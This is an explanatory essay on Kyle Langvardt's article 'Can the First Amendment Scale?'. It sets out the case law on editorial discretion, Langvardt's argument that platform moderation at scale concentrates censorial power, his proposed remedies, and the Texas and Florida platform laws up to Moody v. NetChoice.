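# Kyle Langvardt's "Can the First Amendment Scale?" and free speech law for automated systems

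## The question Langvardt asks and the law he starts from

"Can the First Amendment Scale?" is a 2021 article about free speech law and social media companies by Kyle Langvardt, an American First Amendment scholar who joined the University of Nebraska College of Law in 2020. It appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *First Issue of the Journal of Free Speech Law Now Online*, lists it among eleven papers in a symposium on platform regulation. American courts leave private media owners largely free to choose what they carry, which lawyers call editorial discretion. Langvardt asks whether a freedom that serves free speech at a newspaper still does so at a company like Facebook, which handles millions of other people's posts a day.

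He thinks it does not. He writes in the abstract, posted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kyle Langvardt, "Can the First Amendment Scale?"*, that the hands-off approach then concentrates "unchecked censorial power" in a few companies, and that the law can probably avoid this only through changes that seem to carry significant risks of their own. In *Platform Speech Governance and the First Amendment*, Langvardt (2020) had already called it absurd for a guarantee of free speech to become a mandate for a few corporate heads to rule public discourse.

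The article is about content moderation, in which a platform removes, demotes, promotes or labels its users' posts, whether through people or software. "Scale" in the title refers to how many pieces of other people's speech one company judges. Langvardt wrote before generative AI was widely used (ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022), and his question is about what companies do with speech that someone else produced.

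### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment says that "Congress shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the rule to the states. Under what lawyers call the state action rule, these limits apply only to governments. A private company can therefore delete a post that the state could not ban, such as a lawful but hateful remark about a religion, without violating the author's constitutional rights.

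The rule has a narrow exception. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned an entire town, and held that the state could not punish someone for handing out religious literature there. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Free Speech and the Regulation of Social Media Content*, the Court extended this exception to a shopping mall in 1968 but rejected the extension in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), reasoning that a mall is not the equivalent of a municipality. Plaintiffs have since argued that social media sites are the modern equivalent of company towns, and lower courts have repeatedly rejected the argument.

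A user thus has no First Amendment claim against a platform. But if a legislature intervenes on the user's behalf, the platform may have a First Amendment claim against the government, depending on two further pieces of doctrine.

### Coverage and the levels of scrutiny

Coverage is the threshold question of whether an activity counts as "speech" under the Constitution at all. Whitney (2018), in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, illustrates it with the layout of a grocery store. The manager puts the pharmacy at the back, certain brands at eye level and the candy near the checkout. These choices all convey information to shoppers, but most people would still not call the layout speech, so a law about shelf placement would not raise the special free speech problem that a law about newspaper editorials plainly would. Whitney adds that once an activity counts as speech,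 the people it harms must bear more of that harm themselves, because it is harder for the government to act on their behalf.

Once a court finds that the First Amendment covers an activity, it must still decide whether the activity is protected from the law in question. A city may limit how loud a political rally gets, even though the rally is speech. How much the government must prove depends mainly on whether its law is content-based or content-neutral, a distinction the Supreme Court explained at length in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). A content-based law treats speech differently according to its message. One such ordinance allowed picketing outside a foreign embassy unless the signs criticised that embassy's government. A ban on posting any sign on public property is content-neutral because it applies regardless of the sign's message. Courts also treat a neutrally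 worded law as content-based if its manifest purpose is to regulate a message.

Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails, as it did in 1988 when the Court reviewed the embassy ordinance. Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, gives two early cases in which the Court reasoned this way before it used the label. In 1939 it struck down bans on handing out leaflets in public places, because the cities could achieve their goal of clean streets by punishing people who littered. In 1949 it upheld a ban on "loud and raucous"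 sound trucks, because quieter amplification and door-to-door canvassing remained available.

The choice between the two tests matters a great deal, but less than lawyers once assumed. Challengers often defeat laws under intermediate scrutiny, even though many scholars have described it as a formality that nearly every law survives. Valeska examined 434 federal appellate decisions from 2006 to 2025 and found that challengers won about 40 percent, compared with roughly 27 percent in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. Valeska also warns that two Supreme Court decisions from 2025, one of them about TikTok, show how easily the test can become deferential again. A legislature that writes a content-neutral rule for platforms therefore has a real chance, but no assurance, that the rule will survive.

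### Newspapers, cable and parades

Editorial discretion is the constitutional right of a media owner to decide which content to carry, leave out or feature. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation, ran for the Florida House of Representatives in 1972, and the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him. One called him "Czar Tornillo" and brought up an illegal strike he had led. He demanded that the paper print his replies word for word, and it refused. A 1913 Florida statute gave any candidate whom a newspaper attacked the right to a free reply, as conspicuous as the attack and in the same kind of type, and made refusal a crime.

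Tornillo's lawyer was Jerome Barron, a scholar who had proposed a right of access to the press in 1967. He and his allies made arguments that resemble much of what critics now write about platforms. They argued that in 1791 anyone with a pamphlet could join the debate. By the 1970s, chains owned nearly half of American dailies, effective competition survived in only 4 percent of large cities, and the cost of starting a newspaper kept almost everyone out. As a result, they said, a few owners could shape public opinion and nobody could answer them. The Florida Supreme Court agreed that a right of reply would enlarge free speech.

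The US Supreme Court discussed this argument for several pages and acknowledged that it might have some validity, but unanimously struck the statute down on two grounds. First, the statute penalised a newspaper for what it had printed, because a reply costs money to set and print and takes space from other stories. Editors who feared that penalty might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". Second, the Court said the statute would fail even if replies cost nothing, because choosing what goes into a paper, fairly or unfairly, is the function of editors.

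The first ground applies poorly to a website, which can add a post for almost nothing and has no fixed number of columns. The second does not depend on cost and is more useful to a platform. *Tornillo* is also a problem for anyone who wants to regulate platforms because of their power, since the Court heard that argument about one-newspaper towns and did not accept it as a reason for government to dictate what a paper prints.

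Twenty years later, cable operators and programmers relied on *Tornillo* to challenge the must-carry rules Congress had passed in 1992, which required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. A system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations. Congress feared that cable operators, who competed with broadcasters for advertising, would drop these stations and endanger the free television on which 40 percent of Americans relied. In *Turner* the Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment covered cable operators because they exercise editorial discretion when they choose their stations, even though their staff mostly pass programmes along without reviewing them.

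The operators nonetheless lost on the level of scrutiny, which mattered most. Five justices held that must-carry was content-neutral and called only for the intermediate test. They gave three reasons why *Tornillo* did not control. First, a newspaper triggered the Florida statute by criticising a candidate, whereas nothing a cable operator said could trigger the duty to carry. Second, viewers were unlikely to take a broadcaster's words for the cable operator's own, so the operator would feel no pressure to change its message in response. Third, a cable operator owns the line into the house and can silence a competing speaker "with a mere flick of the switch", while a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying another paper.

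The government had asked for the more lenient standard that the Court applies to broadcasters, arguing that the cable market was just as dysfunctional as the broadcast market. The Court refused because the broadcast standard rests on the scarcity of frequencies, and because merely asserting that a speech market has failed does not excuse a law from ordinary First Amendment tests. It also sent the case back for evidence that local stations were really in danger. The Court upheld the must-carry rules in 1997, as the Justice Department recounts in *Cablevision Sys Corp v FCC Opposition*, a brief in a later cable case.

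The Supreme Court's *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) extended protection for editorial discretion beyond the media. A private veterans' council ran the St. Patrick's Day parade in South Boston and refused to let a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual descendants of Irish immigrants march. The group sued under a Massachusetts law against discrimination in places open to the public, and won in the state courts. The US Supreme Court reversed unanimously, holding that a parade is expression and that forcing the organisers to admit a group whose message they rejected would make them say something they had not chosen to say. The council was protected even though it had admitted most other applicants without much selection and had no single message of its own, which is why the case appeals to platforms that admit nearly everyone and remove a little content.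 One law review note, also titled *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston*, criticised the ruling, arguing that the constitutional amendments after the Civil War had made equality the primary value.

### Shopping centres and law schools

Owners have also lost such cases outright. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), a guard had told students collecting signatures for a petition to leave a privately owned California shopping centre. After *Hudgens*, the federal First Amendment gave them no right to stay, but the California courts found one in the state's constitution. The owner argued before the Supreme Court that California had violated his property rights and his freedom of speech, and he lost on both claims. The Court reasoned that people would probably not take the petitioners' views for his, because he had chosen to open the centre to the public.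 It added that the state had not dictated any particular message and that he could put up a sign disowning those views.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that wanted to keep military recruiters away from their students in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members. The schools challenged the Solomon Amendment, which FIRE's *PruneYard Shopping Center et al. v. Robins et al.*, a case page from a free speech advocacy group, describes. The statute withholds certain federal funds from universities that deny military recruiters the access they give other employers. The schools argued that this condition forced them to carry the military's message, and the Supreme Court ruled against them. Job interviews lack the expressive quality of a parade or an editorial page, so a school that lets a recruiter book an interview room is not speaking, and it remains free to protest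 against the policy.

The outcomes depended on whether the owner was creating its own expressive product and whether the public would attribute the added speech to the owner. A social media feed fits both lines of cases well, because the company ranks and selects posts, somewhat as an editor does, but is also open to anyone who agrees to its terms of service, as a mall is open to the public. Whitney makes the same point about search engines. A law that forces a search engine to list a website compels it to speak if it is like a newspaper, but not if it is like a law school's recruitment fair. None of the five decisions depended on how many items of other people's speech the owner handled, which is the fact Langvardt treats as central.

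### Why courts rarely had to decide

For a long time judges could avoid the choice because of a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. As the Congressional Research Service explains, subsection (c)(1) bars suits that would hold an online service liable for publishing what somebody else wrote, so a person defamed in a post can generally sue the author but not the platform. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", which defeats many complaints from users whose posts were removed. A platform that can win under the statute has little need to argue that it is an editor with constitutional rights, and the court can dismiss the suit without ruling on that argument. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found few decisions on the question, so it compared platforms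 with company towns, with broadcasters and common carriers (businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone), and with newspaper editors.

The rulings that did exist mostly concerned search engines and favoured the companies. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, democracy activists in New York accused the Chinese search engine of hiding their websites at Beijing's request. A federal trial court relied on *Tornillo* and *Hurley* to hold that Baidu's choice of results was protected speech, and another trial court reached a similar result for Google. Whitney cautions against reading too much into these victories because the plaintiffs were mostly small, some had no lawyer, and the judges were under little pressure to examine the comparison with newspapers. Section 230 could postpone the constitutional question only while the disputes were private, as these were. A state law that tells platforms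 which posts to carry raises the question directly, and the Supreme Court did not take up such laws until *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025), that decision left lower courts still struggling with the answer.

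## Langvardt's argument about scale, premise by premise

The abstract of Langvardt's 2021 article, which The Volokh Conspiracy posted, presents the argument in four steps. First, editorial discretion promotes free speech at the small scale of a newspaper. Second, a few platforms judge millions of items a day. Third, the same discretion therefore threatens to give those platforms unchecked power to censor. Fourth, a remedy would weaken the concept of editorial discretion and leave judges a smaller role in defining free speech law.

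The abstract states these steps without defending them, but Langvardt had already published many of the supporting reasons. His *Regulating Online Content Moderation* (2018) describes how the largest platforms judge posts and why courts would struggle to supervise them. The research agenda attached to his 2020 CV sketches a theory of when a platform is powerful enough that government should check it.

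### Scale, audience and volume

Scale in Langvardt's sense is easily confused with audience size, the subject of the *Cardozo Law Review* article *Amplified Speech*. The article opens with a man who wears a jacket with an anti-oil industry slogan into a courthouse, and a chief executive who spends $100,000 on advertisements about the jobs a pipeline will create. Current law protects both equally. *Amplified Speech* argues that audience size should matter, because a speaker's own interest in being heard weakens as the audience grows.

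Langvardt starts from the two interests that justify protecting speakers, autonomy and political participation. Speech serves autonomy because people form their beliefs and gain recognition for them by talking to others, but a familiar or responsive audience serves this purpose best, and the millionth listener adds almost nothing. Political participation supports at most an equal claim to attention for every citizen, and not everyone can be heard by millions. A right to address a mass audience must then rest mainly on its benefit to public debate, so the law may limit mass amplification that damages debate, for instance by crowding out other views. The Supreme Court has not accepted this reasoning. In 1976 it called the idea of restricting some speakers to enhance the voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

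A large audience doesn't always go with a large number of decisions about speech. A national newspaper reaches millions of readers, but its editors choose only a small number of items each day. An email provider's spam filter judges an enormous number of messages, most of which have a single recipient. *Amplified Speech* names the *New York Times* among its mass amplifiers, so its theory could justify some regulation of speech in newspapers, whereas Langvardt's argument is meant to leave newspapers alone. Both arguments apply to Facebook. The volume of text a machine can write is a third measure, since a chatbot could produce a great deal of text without judging anyone's posts.

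### Newspapers as the small-scale case

The first premise is plausible if a writer rejected by one editor can go to another. The abstract mentions only the small scale at which newspapers handle content, not how many newspapers there were. Often there were few, as the Supreme Court heard in *Tornillo*. Langvardt himself, in his research agenda, describes the shift from the printing press to platforms as "the passage of power from one set of monopolists to another". If newspaper owners were monopolists too, the number of owners cannot explain why their discretion was good for free speech.

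The 2018 article suggests a different explanation. A newspaper had little space for outside contributors and controlled only its own pages. Facebook carries everything from the national press to private chats and voice calls on one platform, so its rules also govern ordinary conversation. Langvardt makes a similar point about the 1968 shopping mall decision, which the Court later abandoned. The protesters in that case could still canvass the neighbourhood, but a speaker blocked by Facebook or Twitter effectively loses a whole medium.

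This answer saves the premise but changes why the number of items matters. A shopping site might judge a million product reviews a day without much danger to free speech. The number matters at Facebook because it indicates how much of the public's communication passes through one company. A court or legislature that adopted Langvardt's idea would therefore need to measure something besides volume.

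### Millions of judgments a day

Langvardt does not think platforms could stop moderating. Before the internet, speaking in public took effort and exposed the speaker to embarrassment, so even a small park rarely drew more protesters than it could hold. Online speech is fast, takes little effort and is often anonymous, but it depends on platforms that become unusable when too much spam or abuse gets through. Chatroulette, a site launched in 2009 that paired strangers for video chats, quickly filled with exhibitionists. Reddit, which moderated lightly, admitted in 2015 that its open policies were "stifling free expression" because people stayed away out of fear.

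Large platforms respond with general rules, cheap labour and software. At Facebook, according to the 2018 article, thousands of workers in international call centres each handled about one flagged item every ten seconds. They passed urgent threats and disputed cases to a second tier, and the hardest questions to a third, made up mostly of lawyers and policymakers. Neural networks did a growing share of the sorting. The operation has since grown. In *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly*, an essay from early 2024, Langvardt and Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor, reported that Meta's platforms dealt with billions of pieces of content a day and that moderation cost $5 billion a year and involved 40,000 people.

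The results could be erratic. Facebook removed a Black Lives Matter activist's post that called all white people racist, but left up a congressman's call to hunt down and kill "radicalized" Islamic suspects. It also suspended accounts of Rohingya groups that were reporting the ethnic cleansing of their people in Myanmar. Users who wanted to know why had only brief public guidelines, because the company treated the moderators' actual rulebook as a trade secret until the press obtained parts of it in 2017. These cases show how much a mistake can matter, but not how often moderators make one.

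Few people dispute that platforms work this way, but they disagree about whether it makes any legal difference, since choosing by algorithm is still choosing. In *Content Moderation and the First Amendment*, a Volokh Conspiracy post, the legal scholar Stuart Benjamin (2026) recalls arguing in 2013 that algorithmic editing counts as speech under the Supreme Court's precedents. He reads *Moody* as squarely agreeing, at least for the way social media platforms rank posts. He grants that people have understandable reasons to be unhappy, and calls the prospect of courts striking down laws on websites' algorithmic decisions "striking, and arguably unsettling".

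The objection is fairly strong. People decide what the software should favour, and they can express a preference as clearly through a rule that sorts a million posts as through a decision about one. Newspapers also have general rules, such as a ban on printing profanity. But judges have not settled how far this point extends. In June 2026, *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert, 2026) described lower courts as still working out how platforms' expressive rights relate to their use of algorithms.

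Langvardt had already conceded much of this. In 2018 he wrote that the platforms would "occupy the high ground" in a First Amendment suit, and that the best analyses treat the nonhuman origin of an algorithm's output as irrelevant. He also doubted that the cable precedent would help the government, because the Court had described cable operators as passing programmes along unedited, whereas moderators edit constantly. Benjamin's point is about coverage, which Langvardt's argument does not depend on denying. A court could accept that a ranking algorithm is speech and still give it less protection than a newspaper, as the Supreme Court did with cable operators.

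In his research agenda, Langvardt also considered a more radical reply. A planned article, *Speech and Control*, would deny protection to purely "control-oriented communications". His example is the messages that keep a supply chain running, which transmit information but exist to make outcomes certain and have no necessary connection with what people usually mean by freedom. Langvardt thought the idea might clarify several borderline cases, including the management of information platforms, but acknowledged that its application would be debatable. Content moderation, for example, is hard to classify because a spam filter looks like control, but a rule against hate speech also takes a position on what people should say to one another.

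### Unchecked power

The third premise is that newspaper-style freedom gives a few companies unchecked power to censor. Langvardt uses "censorship" descriptively, for any selective deletion of expression by a public or private authority, including laudable deletions such as the removal of intimate images posted without consent. In the 2018 article, he complains that private companies have state-like powers without the legal limits on a state. Company heads have occasionally said something similar. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called the company "more like a government than a traditional company". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security firm Cloudflare, withdrew its services from a neo-Nazi website in 2017 and then told his staff, "No one should have that power."

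"Unchecked" here means that a judge has no occasion to apply the Constitution. A property owner who wants to remove a speaker may need a court order, and that order is an act of the state to which the First Amendment can apply. The same is true when a politician sues a newspaper for defamation. YouTube can take down a video itself, more quickly and cheaply than through any lawsuit, so the state never acts.

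In his research agenda, Langvardt develops this complaint into a theory, under the working title *Checking Apex Platforms*. He argues that the law should treat a platform as a "nonstate regulator" once it can structure entire markets, an ability he calls "planning at scale". Congress and the executive should then keep it from displacing elected and judicial institutions, and from restricting individual liberties in ways that would be unconstitutional for a government. Courts should regard both aims as compelling interests, which would satisfy one of the two requirements of strict scrutiny. Langvardt uses elections as an example of the danger. Facebook's own experiments showed that small changes to its feed and interface could raise voter turnout and influence users' moods. There was no evidence that any platform had tried to tip an election, but he thought the potential harm was serious enough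 to justify safeguards.

Libertarians answer that a private moderator is less dangerous than a government one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the First Amendment strongly protects a company's right to curate its platform. Inserra (2024), in Cato's *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers*, concedes that prominent platforms may be "biased and imperfect" but maintains that government intervention will only make matters worse. A platform can delete a post or close an account, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone, and its rules apply only on its own site. Another Cato fellow, Thomas Berry, whom Langvardt and Rozenshtein quote, adds that editorial freedom has produced a variety of social media experiences, and that one set of rules for every platform would endanger that variety.

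Langvardt takes the danger of government control seriously. He and Rozenshtein warn that a duty of "nondiscrimination" without limits could give state governments nearly as much unchecked power over social media as the companies claim for themselves. But he does not accept that private control keeps the government out. In 2018 he asked how long it would be before a company came under authoritarian control or its chief gave in to official pressure during a national crisis. A government that wants to suppress a subject has an easier task if it need only persuade a few executives who don't have to explain their decisions to anyone. The Cato argument is stronger where users have real alternatives. Langvardt called Facebook a natural monopoly in 2018, but TikTok's later growth makes that description less convincing.

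If the problem is concentration, perhaps only monopolists should face limits, or competition law could deal with them. Szóka (2025) points out in *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms* that the Court said again in *Moody* that publishers have never been immune from antitrust law. But since 1945 the Court has distinguished a publisher's commercial conduct from its expressive conduct, so antitrust law might reach a platform's dealings with its rivals without giving a judge authority over which posts the platform removes. A special speech rule for monopolists would have to overcome *Tornillo*, where the Court struck down the statute despite the newspaper's local monopoly.

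Langvardt's own theory is a version of this proposal, since it would check only platforms that can structure a market. His argument relies on two separate facts. A few companies control much of public conversation, and each judges more speech than anyone can review. Breaking up Facebook would help with the concentration of control, but moderators and software would still have just as many posts to judge, under the same pressure. Langvardt wrote in 2018 that the moderators' dilemma does not come from any particular company, and he expected it to be permanent.

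### What the remedy would cost

The final premise is that a remedy would weaken the editorial concept and reduce the role of judges. Langvardt explains the second drawback most fully in his 2018 article, where he argued that online communication moves too fast for courts to enforce the rules and that it was unclear whether courts had the institutional capacity to police excessive moderation on their own.

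An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a platform makes 3 million moderation decisions a day and gets 99 percent of them right. That leaves 30,000 errors a day, or about 11 million a year. A court that spent half an hour on each error would need 15,000 hours to review one day's errors, while moderators working at ten seconds an item would need only about 8,300 hours to make all 3 million decisions. Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent would still leave about 1.1 million errors a year, and splitting the company into five would not change the total.

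The example exaggerates the burden in one way, because some errors leave up posts that the rules forbid, and few people would sue over a deleted comment. But it also understates the burden, because a court would have to hear users whose posts the platform had rightly removed to find those whose posts it had removed by mistake.

At this volume, judges could not review every post, but a court could still review a platform's written rules or decide whether its overall error rate was acceptable. Courts already review the procedures of agencies that decide benefit claims in bulk. Langvardt and Rozenshtein suggest a similar approach when they argue that some inconsistency is inevitable at Meta's size, so a user should have to show more than one discriminatory decision, and some fault, to bring a claim. Someone would still have to collect the figures, inspect the software and monitor both as they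 changed. In 2018, Langvardt thought that any programme to regulate moderation would almost certainly rely heavily on an administrative agency. Judges would then mostly review the agency's work, which is probably the diminished role that the 2021 abstract refers to.

In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin describes a similar change. He argues that the speed and scale of digital speech have transformed how it is governed. To cope with the volume, companies have built algorithmic and administrative systems that treat posts differently from how a court would treat a speech claim. Balkin expects reformers on the left and the right to respond by "de-constitutionalizing" internet regulation, which means treating disputes about online speech as technical, statutory and administrative questions. If they succeed, the First Amendment will matter less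 to online expression. Langvardt presents a smaller judicial role as a drawback of protecting users, while Balkin sees it as the most likely strategy for imposing public duties on the companies.

Government supervision of moderation has a serious drawback because American free speech law grew out of hostility to officials who decided in advance what people could publish. Langvardt describes moderation as a vast system of prior restraint, the legal term for such advance control. An agency that supervised it would bring officials close to making the kind of decision the tradition was meant to keep from them. In the 2018 article, he concluded that the better a policy protected users' speech, the more closely the government would have to be involved.

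A weaker editorial concept could also harm newspapers if judges failed to confine it to platforms. Langvardt's earlier work on computer code suggests that refusing to weaken it carries risks too. Courts often say that code is speech, but according to Langvardt they avoid the absurd results of that rule by quietly weakening the protection, which may eventually weaken the law for core speech as well. Langvardt's research agenda does not extend this reasoning to platforms, but by the same logic, judges who gave platforms full editorial rights might find ways to uphold regulation they considered necessary, and the weakened precedents would then apply to newspapers.

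His most serious reservation concerns the state. The research agenda warns of "regulatory escalation", in which attempts to counter a platform's overreach produce "new and dangerous extensions of state power". For example, an agency that audits removals for bias must decide which posts deserve equal treatment, and it may then ask for access to the ranking software and for penalties to back its requests. A company under such supervision would have more reason to please the government. Langvardt argues against leaving moderation to the companies partly because executives yield to official pressure, and his remedy therefore has the same problem.

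Langvardt seems to have become more cautious about this trade. In 2018 he wrote that every form of regulation he had examined had serious pitfalls, but that none was as dangerous as continuing to trust the private sector with online speech rights. The 2021 abstract does not include that comparison.

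## The rules Langvardt proposes in place of the newspaper comparison

Langvardt's alternative to the newspaper comparison has changed considerably. In 2018 he designed a statute and described the agency that would help enforce it. Since 2020 he has mostly written about how judges should review laws that other people draft, including two state laws whose goals he shared but which he thought unconstitutional.

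### A statute with an agency behind it

In the 2018 article, Langvardt argued that only Congress could limit content moderation. Courts would have to rewrite the state action rule to do so. The Federal Communications Commission probably lacked authority, because federal law bars it from treating "information services" as common carriers. A state law would conflict with Section 230's protection for moderation, and it might also burden interstate commerce more than the Constitution allows.

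Langvardt wanted the statute to reach only platforms with market power. A forum for owners of the Fender Telecaster guitar can ban talk of politics and religion, and its members can have those arguments elsewhere. Facebook's users have fewer alternatives, and a company that seeks every possible user has a weak claim that those users speak for it. Because market power is hard to measure for such services, he suggested exempting platforms with fewer than 50 million registered users. He rejected a simpler scheme that would give platforms Section 230 immunity in exchange for accepting speech duties. Under that scheme, small forums would have to give up either their character or their legal protection, and a rich platform could refuse the immunity and delete everything that might lead to a lawsuit.

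The prohibition could be broad, barring dominant platforms from "interfering" with users' freedoms of speech, religion and assembly. But a single wrong decision would not make a platform liable. Langvardt estimated that Facebook's moderators reviewed about 45,000 of the 900,000 items users posted each minute, a pace too fast for anyone to apply Supreme Court tests precisely. A platform would avoid liability if it had clear and well-drawn policies, tried in good faith to follow them and made reasonable efforts to correct clear errors.

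Judges would decide how the new statutory rights relate to traditional speech freedoms, while an agency would monitor daily compliance. Since nobody can tell from a neural network's code why it produced a particular result, the agency would test moderation software by feeding it difficult posts and measuring how often it got them wrong. The agency might also lend ready-made algorithms for common tasks, such as spotting threats, to companies whose own software failed.

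Langvardt also considered a lighter scheme, modelled on the filter that federal law requires in American television sets. Users could switch each kind of moderation on or off, which would answer most of the companies' objections about their own speech rights. But someone would still have to decide which filters users could not switch off, such as the one for child pornography. He concluded that policing those exceptions would take nearly as much work as the full scheme. Mandatory disclosure of moderation rules was more realistic politically, but he doubted that publicity and market pressure could replace a legal right.

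Langvardt called the full scheme "queasy". It would turn free speech into a technical matter of error rates, and later generations might lose interest in a freedom whose workings they never saw. Its main virtue was that it would bring private censorship under public law.

### A test centred on users

In 2020 Langvardt argued that when a law regulates the content policies of dominant platforms, its downstream effects on users' speech should determine whether it violates the First Amendment. A judge using this test would consider how the law affects the people who post on the platform, whereas the Supreme Court in *Tornillo* considered how the right of reply affected the newspaper. A company could still win, but it would have to show that the law harmed its users.

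He also thought that viral, advertising-driven platforms undermine the traditional assumption that public debate can mostly regulate itself. At worst, courts might have to weaken some First Amendment guarantees. He hoped instead for content-neutral measures that would slow online speech and so reduce both manipulation and the need for censorship. One example would be a short delay before anyone can reshare a post, which would apply equally to a rumour and its correction.

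### The Texas and Florida laws

Langvardt later assessed two state laws passed in 2021. Texas's HB20 forbids large social media platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, and defines censorship to include making a post less visible or refusing to place advertisements beside it. Florida's SB7072 bars most moderation of "journalistic enterprises" and of posts by or about political candidates during a campaign. In their February 2024 essay, Langvardt and Rozenshtein described the states' goals as compelling in principle and the platforms' own First Amendment interest as weak, but concluded that both laws were unconstitutional because they were likely to damage users' speech.

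The main example concerns a platform in Texas that carries news about an incident of ethnic violence. First Amendment case law treats offensiveness as a viewpoint, so a viewpoint-neutral platform must also carry false reports that the incident never happened and posts that endorse the violence. It may not demote those posts, and it must keep placing advertisements next to them. Some users and advertisers will then leave. The platform's only lawful way to avoid the loss is to remove everything about the incident, because a ban on the whole subject favours no side.

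To see why this is the cheapest choice, suppose that news and ordinary discussion of the violence earn the platform $2 million, while posts endorsing it would drive away $5 million in advertising. Without the Texas law, the platform deletes the endorsements and keeps the $2 million. Under the law, it can carry everything and lose $3 million, or carry nothing about the violence and break even. A profit-maximising company will carry nothing, so accurate reporting will disappear along with the hateful posts.

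The law's enforcement rules add to the pressure. A user or the state attorney general can sue over a single violation, and only a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees. A plaintiff who loses against Meta can still bring the same claim against Google on identical facts, but once one plaintiff has beaten Meta, others with identical cases win automatically.

The prediction rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is suggestive. When Canada required platforms to pay news outlets for links, Meta removed news articles. Canada had imposed a payment, not a duty to carry, but the episode shows that Meta will drop a whole category of content when the law makes carrying it expensive. In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) recounts a Supreme Court exchange that also supports the prediction. Asked what a platform could do about lawful speech supporting a terrorist organisation, Texas's solicitor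 general replied that it could exclude all speech about terrorist organisations, which would include condemnation.

Langvardt and Rozenshtein would add two safe harbours to a neutrality rule. One would let platforms remove categories of marginal content that reliably threaten their revenue, and the other would let them remove apparent lies. HB20 has exceptions for unlawful speech, incitement and specific threats against protected groups, but none for Holocaust denial or racial disparagement. The revenue exception would need careful limits because advertisers dislike many kinds of controversy, and a broad exception could permit much of the moderation that the rule was supposed to prevent.

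Florida's law has the opposite problem: it would make platforms carry too much. Any registered candidate, however obscure, could post without limit on any subject, and the platform could not suspend the account or demote the posts. The same protection covers what anyone else posts about a candidate. Read literally, the law even stops a platform from honouring a user's decision to block a candidate. Langvardt and Rozenshtein warned that saboteurs could make a platform almost unusable during a campaign. The law also defines journalistic enterprises only by audience and output, and a federal appeals court observed that Pornhub would qualify.

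They suggested several repairs:

- A platform could remove coordinated activity by bots and trolls.
- A cap could limit how much of a user's feed consists of compulsory content, much as the cable rules limited the number of channels for local stations.
- The law could protect posts by candidates without protecting every post about them.
- Platforms could continue to match posts to users' preferences.

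They considered the ban on suspending candidates' accounts reasonable if it stood alone, which suggests the kind of access right they have in mind.

### What *Moody* decided

The Fifth Circuit had upheld the Texas law, reasoning that "censorship" is not protected speech, but the Eleventh Circuit had held that Florida's must-carry provisions violated the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both rulings and returned the cases to the lower courts.

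The reason was procedural. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had brought facial challenges, which seek to strike down a whole law. To win one on free speech grounds, a challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Nobody had assembled the evidence for that comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that the Court thought Facebook's curated News Feed might be an expressive product, while its delivery of private messages might not be. A court would have to determine which services each law covered and how it affected them before judging the law as a whole.

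Justice Elena Kagan went further in her majority opinion. She wrote that platforms' choices about which views to convey are expressive, that the Fifth Circuit had been wrong to think otherwise, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance." But she confirmed that a duty to host other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if it alters or disrupts the host's own expression. She did not decide which level of scrutiny applies to content moderation laws, because she thought the Texas law would fail even the more lenient test.

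Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* reads the opinion as leaving room for content-neutral regulation, competition law and disclosure requirements. Balkinization's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025) finds a tension in the opinion's treatment of disclosure, since newspapers do not normally have to justify their editorial judgments to the state. It argues that the real issue is procedural fairness, or whether companies govern their users arbitrarily.

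There is disagreement about how much of this binds lower courts. According to The Regulatory Review, Langvardt and Rozenshtein argue that only the order returning the cases is binding, and that the discussion of editing is dicta, meaning the court did not need it to reach its result. The distinction matters to them because the opinion at its broadest, in their words as quoted by Monteiro, "appears to foreclose almost any government effort to structure online discourse". Justice Samuel Alito also objected that the discussion was unnecessary. Kagan answered that the Fifth Circuit had misunderstood the law so seriously that it needed guidance before trying again. A Cato Institute analysis emphasises what the majority said about moderation and concludes that it jeopardises much of both laws.

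The two sides also count the Justices differently. Langvardt and Rozenshtein count five, across three concurring opinions, who were sceptical of broad editorial rights for platforms. The other side counts six who accepted such rights: Kagan, the four Justices who joined her whole opinion, and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined its account of the precedents but not its application to these laws. Amy Coney Barrett and Jackson appear in both counts. Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full but wrote separately about cases that might come out differently, and Jackson agreed with the general principles but urged restraint.

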